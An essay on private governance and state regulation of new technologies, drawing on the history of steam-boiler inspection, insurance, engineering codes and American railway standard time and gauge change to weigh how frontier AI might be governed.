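# Private Governance and State Regulation of New Technologies: Lessons from Railways, Finance and the Internet for AI

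## The functions of governance and the forms of private and state control

In private governance, bodies outside government, such as firms, industry associations, insurers and standards bodies, make rules, check that they are followed or enforce them. In state regulation, public authorities do the same work with the backing of law. Most new technologies of the last two centuries have had both. Insurers inspected steam boilers, stock exchanges disciplined brokers and engineers wrote the technical standards of the internet. Legislatures took over some tasks and left others to private bodies.

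People now dispute the same division for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the firms that build them. *On Private Governance*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, argues that America should for now rely on private governance at least as much as on law, because nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of an AI system and the first rules will probably be wrong. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, had already accepted that governments move too slowly for AI, but objected that self-regulation lacks political accountability and leaves most of the power with companies that have a conflict of interest. It is hard to judge between these positions without separating the different functions of governance.

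### Five functions

Governing involves writing rules, checking whether people follow them, settling disputes about what they mean, and punishing breaches. Hyperdimensional defines it in much this way. A fifth function, which needs separate treatment, is dealing with externalities, the costs that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. Mayer and Gereffi's *Regulation and Economic Globalization* describes controlling these costs as historically a task of governments, though private bodies have lately taken on some of it.

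Different bodies can do these jobs for the same rule. In an example from Clark and Hadfield, California requires garages that repair car air conditioning to own testing equipment that meets a standard written by the Society of Automotive Engineers, a private body. The state enforces the standard. Under Europe's "right to be forgotten", public law created the right to have search results removed, and private search companies hear the claims. Google estimated in 2016 that its internal panels were deciding close to 600 claims a day.

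### From voluntary code to direct regulation

The forms of control run from arrangements that firms can ignore at little cost to rules backed by prison.

| Form | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Heaviest usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | The firms | Often each firm for itself | Bad publicity |
| Club with expulsion | The members | The club, or inspectors it hires | Loss of membership |
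| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | An industry body, under a government supervisor | The industry body | Fines or exclusion from the trade |
| Delegated certification | Usually the state | A private certifier | Loss of the approval needed to sell |
| Direct regulation | The state | Public inspectors | Fines, loss of licence, prison |

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), while private firms that certify the quality of medical devices do work delegated by the state. Clark and Hadfield set out several kinds of direct regulation. Prescriptive rules tell a firm what to do, and licensing requires it to get permission before it starts. Performance-based rules set a required result and let the firm choose the method. Management-based rules require the firm to assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. Management-based regulation looks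 much like self-regulation, except that the state can punish a firm that has no plan.

The table omits private power that comes from buying and selling. A gatekeeper, such as an insurer or a browser maker, is a firm that can shut others out of a market by refusing to deal with them. It can impose rules even on firms that have not joined any association. *The New Self-Governance* (Maurer, 2017) describes how European supermarkets imposed food safety rules on their suppliers in the 1990s, after the mad cow disease scandals. Small suppliers mostly complied because they could not afford to lose so large a customer. Maurer also lists the general attractions of private rules: private bodies nearly always act faster than governments, can act when politics is deadlocked, work across borders and know more about what is technically feasible.

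Even private schemes usually involve the state. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, place dozens of schemes on a triangle by how much firms, campaign groups and states each share in running them. They add that no scheme is entirely private, since every participant is subject to some state's law. Often the law has a more direct role. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, finds that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. A state backstop is a public authority's power to step in, overrule or punish when a private body fails to act.

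### Who gains by breaking the rule

The amount of enforcement a rule needs depends largely on whether the firms it binds would gain by breaking it. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) bases its account of standards on this distinction and matches different problems to different mixes of private and public control. An example of two railways, with profits in arbitrary units, shows why.

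**(a) Choosing a gauge.** Two railways each choose a track gauge, the distance between the rails. If the gauges match, wagons run straight through and each railway earns 5. If they differ, workers must transfer the freight between wagons at the junction, and each railway earns 1. Once both use the same gauge, a railway that changes its gauge cuts its own earnings from 5 to 1, so nobody has to watch for cheating. Such a rule is a coordination standard, which each party gains by following once others do.

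Agreement can still take some bargaining. Suppose the railways have already laid different gauges and converting costs 2. The one that converts ends with 3 and the other with 5. Both do better than the 1 they would get by keeping different gauges, but each would prefer that the other convert. They need a forum, and perhaps a deadline, more than they need enforcement. American railways changed gauge this way.

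**(b) Fitting safety equipment.** Now each railway decides whether to fit costly safety equipment, such as couplers that save workers from stepping between wagons. Wagons travel over both lines, so each railway's spending also protects the other's staff. Each railway earns 3 if both fit the equipment and 1 if neither does. If only one does, it earns 0 and the other earns 4.

Each railway earns more by skipping the safety equipment, whatever the other does. If the other fits it, skipping raises profit from 3 to 4. If the other skips it, skipping raises profit from 0 to 1. Both therefore skip it and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both fitted it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A safety standard, which is a rule that reduces harm but costs the firm that follows it, would solve the problem.

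Two railways that deal with each other for years may keep cooperating without outside help. If one stops cooperating, it gains 1 this year, but if the other then stops for good, the first loses 2 in every later year, earning 1 instead of 3. This threat is enough to sustain cooperation if each railway cares about the future and can see what the other is doing. It is weaker among forty railways, or when nobody can inspect the equipment from outside. Consistent with this, Mascini's literature review on when private parties add something to public regulation, *What should governments take into account ...*, finds that self-regulation works better in smaller and more homogeneous industries.

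**(c) Harming outsiders.** Suppose two firms each gain 4 by dumping waste in a river, and people downstream lose 10 in total. Society is 2 worse off. Unlike the members in the coupler case, who wanted a rule but were tempted to break it, the members of these firms' club do not want the rule. Better inspection or harsher penalties inside the club would change nothing, because no member would propose them.

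In principle, the people downstream could pay the firms 9 to stop, and everyone would be better off. But they would first have to find one another, agree on who pays what, and know about the harm in time. A court can get the firms to stop more directly. If it makes each firm pay for the 5 of damage it causes, each loses 1 by carrying on.

However, firms do sometimes restrain themselves for the sake of outsiders. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, accepts that a firm has no reason to curb a pure externality, but argues that boycotts, lawsuits and the threat of regulation can shift the cost back onto the firm. Tuna fishing is the strongest example. In the 1980s newspapers reported that tuna fishermen were killing dolphins. According to Maurer, the largest processor, Star Kist, feared a lasting loss of customers, so it wrote a dolphin-safe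 standard with the campaign group Earth Island and announced that it would buy no other tuna. Two rivals followed almost immediately, and the three had 84 percent of American canned tuna sales. By 2007 dolphin deaths from fishing had fallen from 80,000 a year to 3,000. American diplomacy and legislation also promoted dolphin protection, though Maurer thinks they had relatively little effect.

Private governance can therefore sometimes control harm to outsiders, but only if somebody with power over the firms cares about that harm. Public anger may also fall on a whole industry at once. Suppose each firm still gains 4 from the activity, but each firm's conduct now sets off a backlash that costs both firms 3. A firm that carries on is 1 better off than if it stopped, whatever the other does, but if both carry on, each ends at minus 2. The river case now has the same structure as the coupler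 problem, because both firms want a common rule and each wants to be exempt from it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes frontier AI in these terms. One careless developer could devastate the entire industry, yet competition gives each developer a strong incentive to cut corners and let its rivals bear most of the cost.

### What expulsion can and cannot do

A club usually counters that temptation with the threat of expulsion. In the coupler example, skipping is worth 1 to a railway, so the threat deters it only if membership is worth more than 1. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, membership must be worth more than 2. The smaller the share of breaches a club catches, the more valuable membership must be for the threat to work.

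Some clubs can enforce their rules by expelling members. At the medieval Champagne fairs, a trader who broke a bargain could be barred from the fairground and so lose access to the market. Modern trade associations generally have less to withhold. Jennifer Nash, writing on associations' environmental codes, notes that firms enjoy many of the collective benefits, such as the gains from lobbying, without joining. Where the public cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, they all benefit from the industry's good reputation, and a firm that faces punishment can resign, as Lenox observes. If membership does impress the public but nobody checks members' conduct, the worst performers have the most reason to join.

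Antitrust law limits how far a club can go to make exclusion more damaging. During the Great Depression, American garment manufacturers set up their own agencies to punish small shops for breaches of "business ethics". The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbade such "extra-judicial tribunals". According to Maurer, nobody has clearly defined the phrase since. Expulsion must harm a firm enough to discipline it, but a club risks breaking the law if expulsion could ruin the firm. Legislatures can remove this difficulty by making membership a condition of doing business and putting a supervisor over the club, which turns it into a self-regulatory organization (SRO).

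Industry self-regulation does not bind firms that never join. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes this point about companies that run AI models for customers. An industry body could bind its own members, but not a company that stays outside or someone who modifies a model with freely downloadable weights. The paper deliberately excludes from its definition of self-regulation any consortium that sets up independent auditors or accredited laboratories, and it acknowledges that such consortia could do better.

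### Two grounds of legitimacy

A governing body has legitimacy when those it binds and those it affects accept its right to make rules. It may lack legitimacy even if it can enforce its rules. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) uses Lincoln's Gettysburg Address to distinguish two grounds for that acceptance. Government "by the people" is legitimate because its decisions come from the preferences of those who must obey them. Government "for the people" is legitimate because its rules solve problems that people could not solve separately. Political scientists call these input and output legitimacy.

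The second ground is usually enough for a track gauge, because even passengers who had no vote on it can see whether the trains run through. The river is a harder case because every member of the club had a say and benefits from the absence of a rule, while the people downstream got neither a vote nor a benefit. Scharpf described the same gap between the people who decide and the people who live with the result, but he was writing about states whose economic decisions spill over their borders.

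Maurer complains that output legitimacy does not help identify a bad institution before it does damage. The complaint is strongest where failures are rare and large. An industry with a 5 percent chance of disaster each year has about a 60 percent chance of getting through a decade without one, and its rules will seem to work until a disaster happens.

Giving outsiders a say is the obvious way to make a private body more legitimate, but the body must then decide how much say each group gets. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, required approval from six separate chambers, under voting rules that made suppliers a permanent minority. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput", or how openly and accountably a body conducts its business, to input and output as grounds for legitimacy. Throughput can be used to test whether outsiders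 had a real say.

### How far historical cases can settle the matter

The cases that people remember are unrepresentative. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, chosen primarily because influential people were already proposing to copy how they had been governed. *Recalibrating Risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues 2017) studied oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes that were typically followed by changes in regulation. These selections suit the purpose of each study, but they can't show how often private control fails, because a scheme that prevents accidents for thirty years leads to no commission of inquiry and few books.

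Disasters also tend to make state control look better than it is in simple before-and-after comparisons with private control. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Balleisen and colleagues give exceptions in both directions. Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps produced no significant regulatory change, and America's Acid Rain Program of 1990 came without a preceding crisis. Where the pattern holds, the state takes over after an exceptionally bad year for the private body, and a more ordinary year tends to follow whether or not the new law does anything. The law may also take so long to arrive that the technology has changed, since Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, finds that the process often takes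 a decade or more.

Historians would like to compare an industry under a rule with the same industry in the same years without it, but they rarely can. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing nuclear technology and AI, reports the concern that a single case can support very few conclusions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends comparison between cases as a standard method in economics, law and public health, but says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of the oil and tobacco firms it discusses.

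In the chemical industry, researchers could compare the emissions of firms that joined a private safety programme with those of firms that stayed out, though the joiners were not a random sample. On the railways, they can compare how companies handled two different problems, choosing a gauge and paying for safer couplers, because many of the same companies faced both within a few years of each other.

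## Steam boilers: insurers, engineers and inspection laws

Steam boilers allow a comparison of public and private control in the same decades. From 1838, federal law required inspection of the boilers on American steamboats. Factory boilers in both America and Britain were left to their owners and private inspectors for most of the nineteenth century. A boiler explodes when its walls can no longer hold the steam inside, often because corrosion has thinned the metal or because low water has let the fire overheat the plates. Explosions often killed passengers, workers or neighbours, who had no say in how the owner ran the boiler.

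### The steamboat acts

Alabama passed a steamboat inspection law in 1826, and five other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws almost useless because each covered only travel within the state. The federal government began with research. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that an explosion that killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830 led the Treasury to fund experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science. The researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in overheated boilers broke down into explosive hydrogen, and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

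The U.S. Congress passed an inspection law in 1838, after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The act required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria for passing or failing a boiler. Congress excluded inspectors with an interest in making engines or boilers, but inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection, so they depended on the people they were checking. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a careful visual inspection was nearly useless without a pressure test. The act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

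More explosions brought Congress back to the subject in 1852. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, reports more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the new act. The rates compiled by Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) in all of 1852, so the entry's figure is either too high or includes deaths on other waters.

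The 1852 act set up a federal Steamboat Inspection Service at public expense. Its inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak boiler would fail during the test rather than on the river. Working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boats had to keep the boiler supplied with water and carry a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. A passenger steamboat could not get its papers until it met these requirements.

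Inspectors also gained the power to license engineers and pilots, which steamboat owners had asked for. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma among the owners by ending the temptation to hire cheaper, unqualified engineers.

The table averages the yearly rates for the western rivers, counting the miles travelled by both passengers and crew.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
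|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, so these averages alone can't show that either act worked. After allowing for that trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the 1838 act. Using two statistical models, they estimate that the 1852 act cut both explosions and deaths by between 65 and 83 percent. The benefit shrank with time. The earlier trend would have produced more than four times as many explosions as actually happened in 1853, and about 1.7 times as many in 1860.

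These estimates rest on only eight years of data after the act, and boats were changing in the same years. Most explosions happened at or near the dock, because the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. Shortly before 1852 many boats fitted a separate pump that kept working, and better water gauges arrived at about the same time. Langlois and colleagues tried other starting dates and found no effect for 1848 or 1850, which supports crediting the law, but a weaker effect for 1854 and 1856. They also suspect that federal research did more for safety than federal inspection. Only 500 copies of the Franklin Institute's report were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it until 1849, when the Patent Office published 10,000 copies of long extracts.

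Public inspectors could also enforce a bad technical idea. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes how the Treasury had put the Evans safety guard, which used a heat-sensitive alloy to warn of danger in the boiler, on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. The device apparently did not work well. The engineers who had to use it called it a "humbug", and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

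### Inspection joined to insurance

The steamboat acts did not cover factory boilers, and British law did not regulate them either. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports 104 recorded explosions of land boilers in the 1840s, which killed 209 people, and 483 in the 1860s, which killed 710. Better recording explains some of the increase and the spread of steam power explains more of it, but deaths grew faster than engine horsepower.

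In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. The association's inspectors regularly examined the boilers and reported on them, but members did not have to follow their advice. Fairbairn wanted to reduce explosions and also to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

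The association at first refused to sell insurance because it believed that insurance would make owners careless. Its customers disagreed, because the association lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. From 1859 rival companies sold inspection and insurance together, and by 1864 they had taken enough business to force the association to offer its own guarantee. Businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, also combined the two when they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866, a year after the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed, by the company's count, over 1,800 people. According to the company, its founders reasoned that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would guarantee its quality.

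An insurer has more reason to prevent explosions when it covers more of the damage. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose a boiler has a 1 in 500 chance of exploding in a year and would do £3,000 of damage, the amount done in a disaster at Batley in Yorkshire that also killed sixteen people. An insurer that covers all the damage expects to pay out £6 a year. An inspection that costs £1.50 and halves the risk cuts that by £3, so it is worth doing. If the policy covers only £100, the expected payout is 20 pence and the same inspection saves only 10 pence, so the insurer does better to skip it. British boiler owners often bought policies of about £100 to get cheap inspection, and with so little at stake, the insurer sometimes did not inspect. Nuclear operators later formed a mutual insurer that also tied insurance to inspection, and some researchers now propose insurance for AI developers.

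The calculation excludes the sixteen deaths at Batley. An insurer takes account of harm to outsiders only if the law makes the owner pay for it, and Victorian law seldom did. One boiler maker told Parliament that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt". To win damages, an injured worker usually had to prove that the employer was personally negligent, and for much of the century the law discouraged insurance against claims by the public.

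Private inspection also reached too few boilers. In 1870 independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 in Britain, under a fifth of even the lowest estimate of the total. Bartrip reports that the boilers they inspected had good safety records, but witnesses suggested that careful owners were the ones who signed up. If a boiler failed inspection, the insurer could only refuse to renew the policy. Some owners kept using rejected boilers, and a few of these caused disasters.

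By 1920 the American company's inspectors had carried out 3.8 million internal inspections, condemned almost 30,000 boilers and found more than 600,000 dangerous defects, according to *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, Cook's history of boiler regulation in California. These totals are not enough to work out what share of American boilers the company inspected.

### Why Britain chose inquiries

Members of Parliament introduced a bill for compulsory public inspection of boilers in 1869 but withdrew it after the private inspection bodies objected. A parliamentary committee then considered the question. Nine of its members sat for Lancashire, where the inspection companies were based, and its chairman belonged to the governing committee of the Manchester association. In 1871 the parliamentary committee advised against compulsory inspection, arguing that preventable explosions were too rare to justify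 it and that owners would take less care if an official had approved their boilers. It preferred to make owners of burst boilers prove that the cause was beyond their control.

Nobody with much power was pressing for more regulation. The Home Office and the Board of Trade each said boilers were the other's responsibility. Trade unions took no interest until the mid-1870s, and then asked mainly for boiler attendants to be tested. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882, sponsored by the president of the Manchester association, required owners to report explosions to the Board of Trade, which could hold an inquiry. These inquiries were still an improvement on coroners' juries, which had little technical knowledge and nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death. An 1880 law had made employers liable for more injuries, so the unions hoped a finding of neglect would now cost the owner money.

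Bartrip thinks the Manchester association's inspections almost certainly delayed government action. The scheme was voluntary and covered fewer than one boiler in five, so it would also have helped to delay public inspection of boilers it did not cover.

Deaths fell anyway, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 51 in 1878–1881 and 31 in 1882–1885, while the number of boilers in use rose steeply. Most of this decline came before the act could have had any effect. Makers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865 and riveting by machine in the 1870s. Bartrip also lists private inspection, better-trained staff, the 1880 liability law and medical care that saved some of the injured, but his figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

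### The engineers' code becomes law

American factories had no such decline in total explosions. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the society's first decade. By the early 1900s, according to Cook, 300 to 400 violent explosions killed 400 to 500 people each year. The Hartford company had by then been inspecting boilers for almost forty years. But there were far more boilers, and typical steam pressure had risen from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. Private inspection may therefore have prevented many explosions without reducing the total.

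On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion levelled the building, killed 58 people and injured 117. A five-member Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short set of rules, which the state legislature endorsed. The rules included pressure limits, such as 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers, and requirements for rivets and plugs.

Ohio, Michigan and other states wrote their own codes. A boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next, and makers found it expensive to satisfy every state's code. ASME began work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as the 1914 edition. This safety standard was also partly a coordination standard, because it saved makers from building to several specifications.

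Some makers still fought the code because they objected to its limits on pressure or thought its rules too complicated, and several railway managers wanted separate inspection requirements. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, accused the society of promoting state control of boiler design and of trying to sabotage his company. In California, western makers feared that larger eastern firms would take over their market. But Cook reports that the state's leading maker built more boilers in the three years after California adopted the code than in the ten years before, and at 30 percent lower cost.

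California's 1917 rules show how private groups and the state shared the work. ASME had written the code, and the state printed it in full and gave it legal force. Committees of boiler makers, users, insurers, unions and officials drafted the accompanying orders. The state did not have to inspect a boiler if an insurance company did, but the insurer's inspector had to pass an exam for a state certificate of competency. Insurers had to file reports within 21 days and tell the state when they cancelled a policy. The cancellation notices addressed a weakness of the British system, in which an owner could lose insurance and keep using the boiler. Public inspectors' offices from several states and cities, including St. Louis, formed a National Board in 1919, and California was using its exam by 1925.

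By 1982 the code was law in 46 states, and ASME says it is now law in 49. The society says boilers built to the code have an outstanding safety record, but gives no count of explosions to support this. Steel and welding improved over the same century, and many factories replaced their own steam engines with electricity from power stations, changes that could also have reduced explosions. Although the code is better known, the best evidence that compulsory inspection saves lives therefore still comes from the steamboats.

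Safety rules for electrical goods developed in much the same way. Fire insurers paid when bad wiring burned down a building, and in 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for installing electrical wiring. Insurers charged lower premiums for buildings that met such rules and had approved products. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers had backed since it began in the 1890s, tested wires, switches and sockets and published a list of those it approved in 1898. Insurers and professional societies agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897, and states and cities later wrote it into law. As with boilers, private bodies had a financial reason to develop the rules, and legislation extended them to people over whom insurers had no influence.

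### Failures after the code became law

Once a private code has the force of law, whoever interprets it can shut a competitor out of the market. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for low-water cutoffs, which shut off a boiler's fuel when its water falls too low. In 1971 a small rival, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a cutoff that included a time delay. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the boiler code.

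James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped to write a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who could answer without consulting the subcommittee by treating the reply as "unofficial". The reply went out on ASME's stationery, signed by a staff member who had not checked it. It warned that a time delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The warning was bad engineering, because a cutoff placed high enough could allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

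Hydrolevel complained, and in 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. After a newspaper reported the affair, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It did not discover that James had helped to draft the original question; this came out only when James testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued ASME and others, including Hartford, which settled. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold everything for salvage value except the lawsuit.

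The U.S. Supreme Court held that ASME was liable under antitrust law even if it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority reasoned that only ASME could supervise its volunteers systematically, and that making liability depend on its approval would encourage it to avoid learning what they did. The three dissenting justices pointed out that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed a non-profit society to triple damages.

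*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, recommends that committees balance the interested parties and that members disclose their interests. Balance alone would not have helped Hydrolevel, because the full subcommittee never saw the first reply, but a rule barring people from answering questions they had helped to write would have helped. ASME could hardly have avoided conflicts of interest, since many of the people who knew enough to interpret the code worked for the firms it governed.

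A fatal accident in St. Louis in 2017 raised the question of whether a company's own employees can inspect its equipment. A corroded steam vessel at the Loy-Lange Box Company exploded, killed a worker, flew about 520 feet and crashed through the roof of another business, where it killed three more people. In Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City's Boiler Standards After Blast*, a city spokeswoman defended the local practice of relying on licensed engineers employed by the company, who could watch a boiler constantly. The National Board's director replied that nobody can be objective about equipment their employer wants to keep running. The facts partly support the director. The company's engineers noticed a leak on the Friday, but the plant finished the day's production, and the vessel exploded during the Monday start-up. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pressure Vessel Explosion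 at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022) also found that outside checks had failed. City law required an annual public inspection, but the company had never registered the vessel, and city inspectors never examined it in twenty years. They were short of staff and gave boilers low priority because licensed engineers ran them. The company's insurer did not inspect the vessel either. In 2012 a repair firm left thin, corroded metal in place, and the independent inspector assigned to the job approved the work after attending only the final pressure test.

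## Railways: standard time, track gauge and safety equipment

In the 1880s, American railways agreed among themselves on standard time and a common track gauge, the distance between the rails. In the same decade, coupling freight cars injured thousands of railway workers a year, but most companies did not fit safer couplers until Congress required them to.

### Standard time

Before 1883, most towns set their clocks by the sun, and each railway ran on the local time of some city, usually a large one. North American railways used 49 different times, and lines using different times met or crossed at nearly 300 places. *The Economics of Time Zones* (White 2005) cites an account of six time standards for trains at Pittsburgh.

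Bartky (1989) argues in *The Adoption of Standard Time* that the railways could have carried on without standard time. Dispatchers controlled trains by telegraph, and a company could draw up a safe timetable on any clock as long as it used only one. White takes the confusion more seriously and cites wrecks that a historian traced to poorly synchronised time. But both think the railways acted when they did because they feared legislation. In 1881 Connecticut made New York City's time the state standard, over the objections of railways that ran on Boston time. A bill in Congress would have made railways print Washington time in their schedules. It failed in 1882, but its supporters were expected to try again.

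William F. Allen was secretary of the General Time Convention, where railway managers agreed on timetables for through trains. In April 1883 he urged them to "settle this question among ourselves" before the state legislatures did it for them. Allen's plan had five zones, each an hour apart, with boundaries at places where railways already changed their clocks. This cut the number of points where different times met to about 40. Most companies only had to move their clocks by a few minutes, and many did not need a new timetable.

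In August, Allen sent 570 railways a circular and maps and asked each for a decision. By 11 October, companies with about 79,000 of the country's roughly 113,000 miles of track had agreed. By early November the figure was about 100,000 miles, and the remaining companies had said they would conform if the others did. On Sunday 18 November, the Louisville & Nashville stopped every train where it was for eighteen minutes while staff turned back their watches.

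The railways had no power over city clocks. White treats the cities' decision as a coordination game in which no city would gain by switching alone, like the choice of gauge between two railways. Allen and his allies therefore persuaded several large eastern cities to announce the change in advance. Other cities could believe these announcements because a city that backed out after announcing the change would throw its own businesses into confusion. White admits that the records only partly explain why these cities agreed to go first. Lobbying played a part, and a vice president of the Pennsylvania Railroad offered to arrange "some little pressure" on Western Union, which supplied New York's time signal. Seventy of the hundred principal American cities changed at once.

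The cities that refused were mostly near the edges of the zones, where the new time differed most from solar time. Allen had promised a gap of about thirty minutes at most, but in the central zone it reached 66 minutes. In Savannah the sun would have set at 4:20 on 1 December instead of 4:55, and after a trial the city went back to local time. Detroit, Bangor and several cities in Ohio also refused. Among the railways, only two short lines around Pittsburgh had not adopted standard time by the end of 1884, and they adopted it when the city did in 1887.

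Bartky notes that the railways did not concern themselves with a city's difficulties when they drew the time zones. Congress made standard time federal law in 1918, and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, then moved the boundaries so that they no longer ran through cities. Railways could still use one zone's time past a boundary, up to a convenient station.

### Two days in 1886

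Most southern railways had laid their rails 5 feet apart, while nearly all other American railways used 4 feet 8.5 inches. Where the two met, crews raised each car with a steam-powered lift and swapped the wheels underneath. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, reports that one southern railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, spent about $33,000 on these transfers in 1885, equal to 21 percent of its net income. The $33,000 excludes business lost to delays.

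A railway could do little about this alone. If a line on the northern border of the region changed its gauge, the break would move to the other end of the line. If a line in the interior changed first, its freight would face two breaks instead of one. Two large lines from the Midwest, the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, had enough traffic of their own to convert anyway, in 1881 and 1885 respectively. Their conversions put pressure on their rivals.

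The remaining companies already had a place to meet, because most of the large ones belonged to the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that fixed freight rates. They agreed in July 1885 to convert, and the following February they set the dates and chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches. This matched the gauge of the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection, and was close enough to standard gauge for the same cars to run on both.

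In the weeks before the gauge change, crews prepared the track and altered some of the engines and cars. On 31 May and 1 June 1886 they moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of line. *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3*, an engineering paper from 1887, describes how a push car followed the workers to test the new gauge. A work train with 20 or 25 men then set out from each end of the section. If it caught up with a gang that had not finished, everyone on board got off to help, and no ordinary train could pass until the work was finished. Part 5 of the paper puts the total cost at about $1.33 million, including only about $140,000 for track labour on the day of the change.

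By 1887, 92 percent of southern track was compatible with the national standard, up from 29 percent in 1885. A railway that kept the old gauge would have cut itself off from its neighbours as well as from the North. The cartel also had a history of refusing through traffic to railways that would not join, although Gross does not report that it threatened to do this over the gauge.

### Who kept the savings

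The cartel kept monthly records of freight to share out traffic among its members, and Gross used them to find out who benefited. The data cover 52 routes from four northern ports to thirteen southern cities between 1883 and 1890. Merchandise could travel the whole way by rail, or by steamship to a southern port and then inland. Freight that came by sea avoided the break in gauge, so Gross compared rail with steamship traffic before and after the change. Gross also compared short routes with long ones, because swapping the wheels cost the same whatever the distance and so made up more of the cost of a short journey.

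The railways' share of freight rose from 40 to 56 percent on the shortest quarter of routes. On the longest quarter it fell from 23 to 19 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Gross estimates that on a 500-mile route, rail traffic grew by half and steamship traffic fell by 30 percent. The effect disappeared at about 700 to 750 miles. Total freight grew no faster on short routes than on long ones.

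Freight did not get cheaper either. Gross compared 468 freight rates on 36 routes from just before the change and a year after it. Nearly all were identical, and the few that changed rose slightly. Shares in the Louisville & Nashville, which crossed the southern border, rose by 17 percentage points more than overall market movements would predict in the weeks around the change. Shares in the Richmond & Danville, another border line, did much the same, but shares in interior railways did not.

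The railways on the border therefore seem to have kept most of the money, partly at the expense of the steamship companies. Shippers got a faster service at the old price. The finding about total freight is less certain than the one about prices, because comparing short and long routes would not show any growth that was equal on both.

Gross goes further and argues that the cartel may have made the change possible. To take invented figures, suppose conversion costs a railway $150,000 and saves it $1 on each of 100,000 tons a year. If it keeps its rates unchanged, it recovers the cost in eighteen months. But if a rival on the same route also converts, and the two undercut each other until rates fall by $1 a ton, shippers get the whole saving and neither railway recovers any of its cost. Railways that expect such a price war will not convert.

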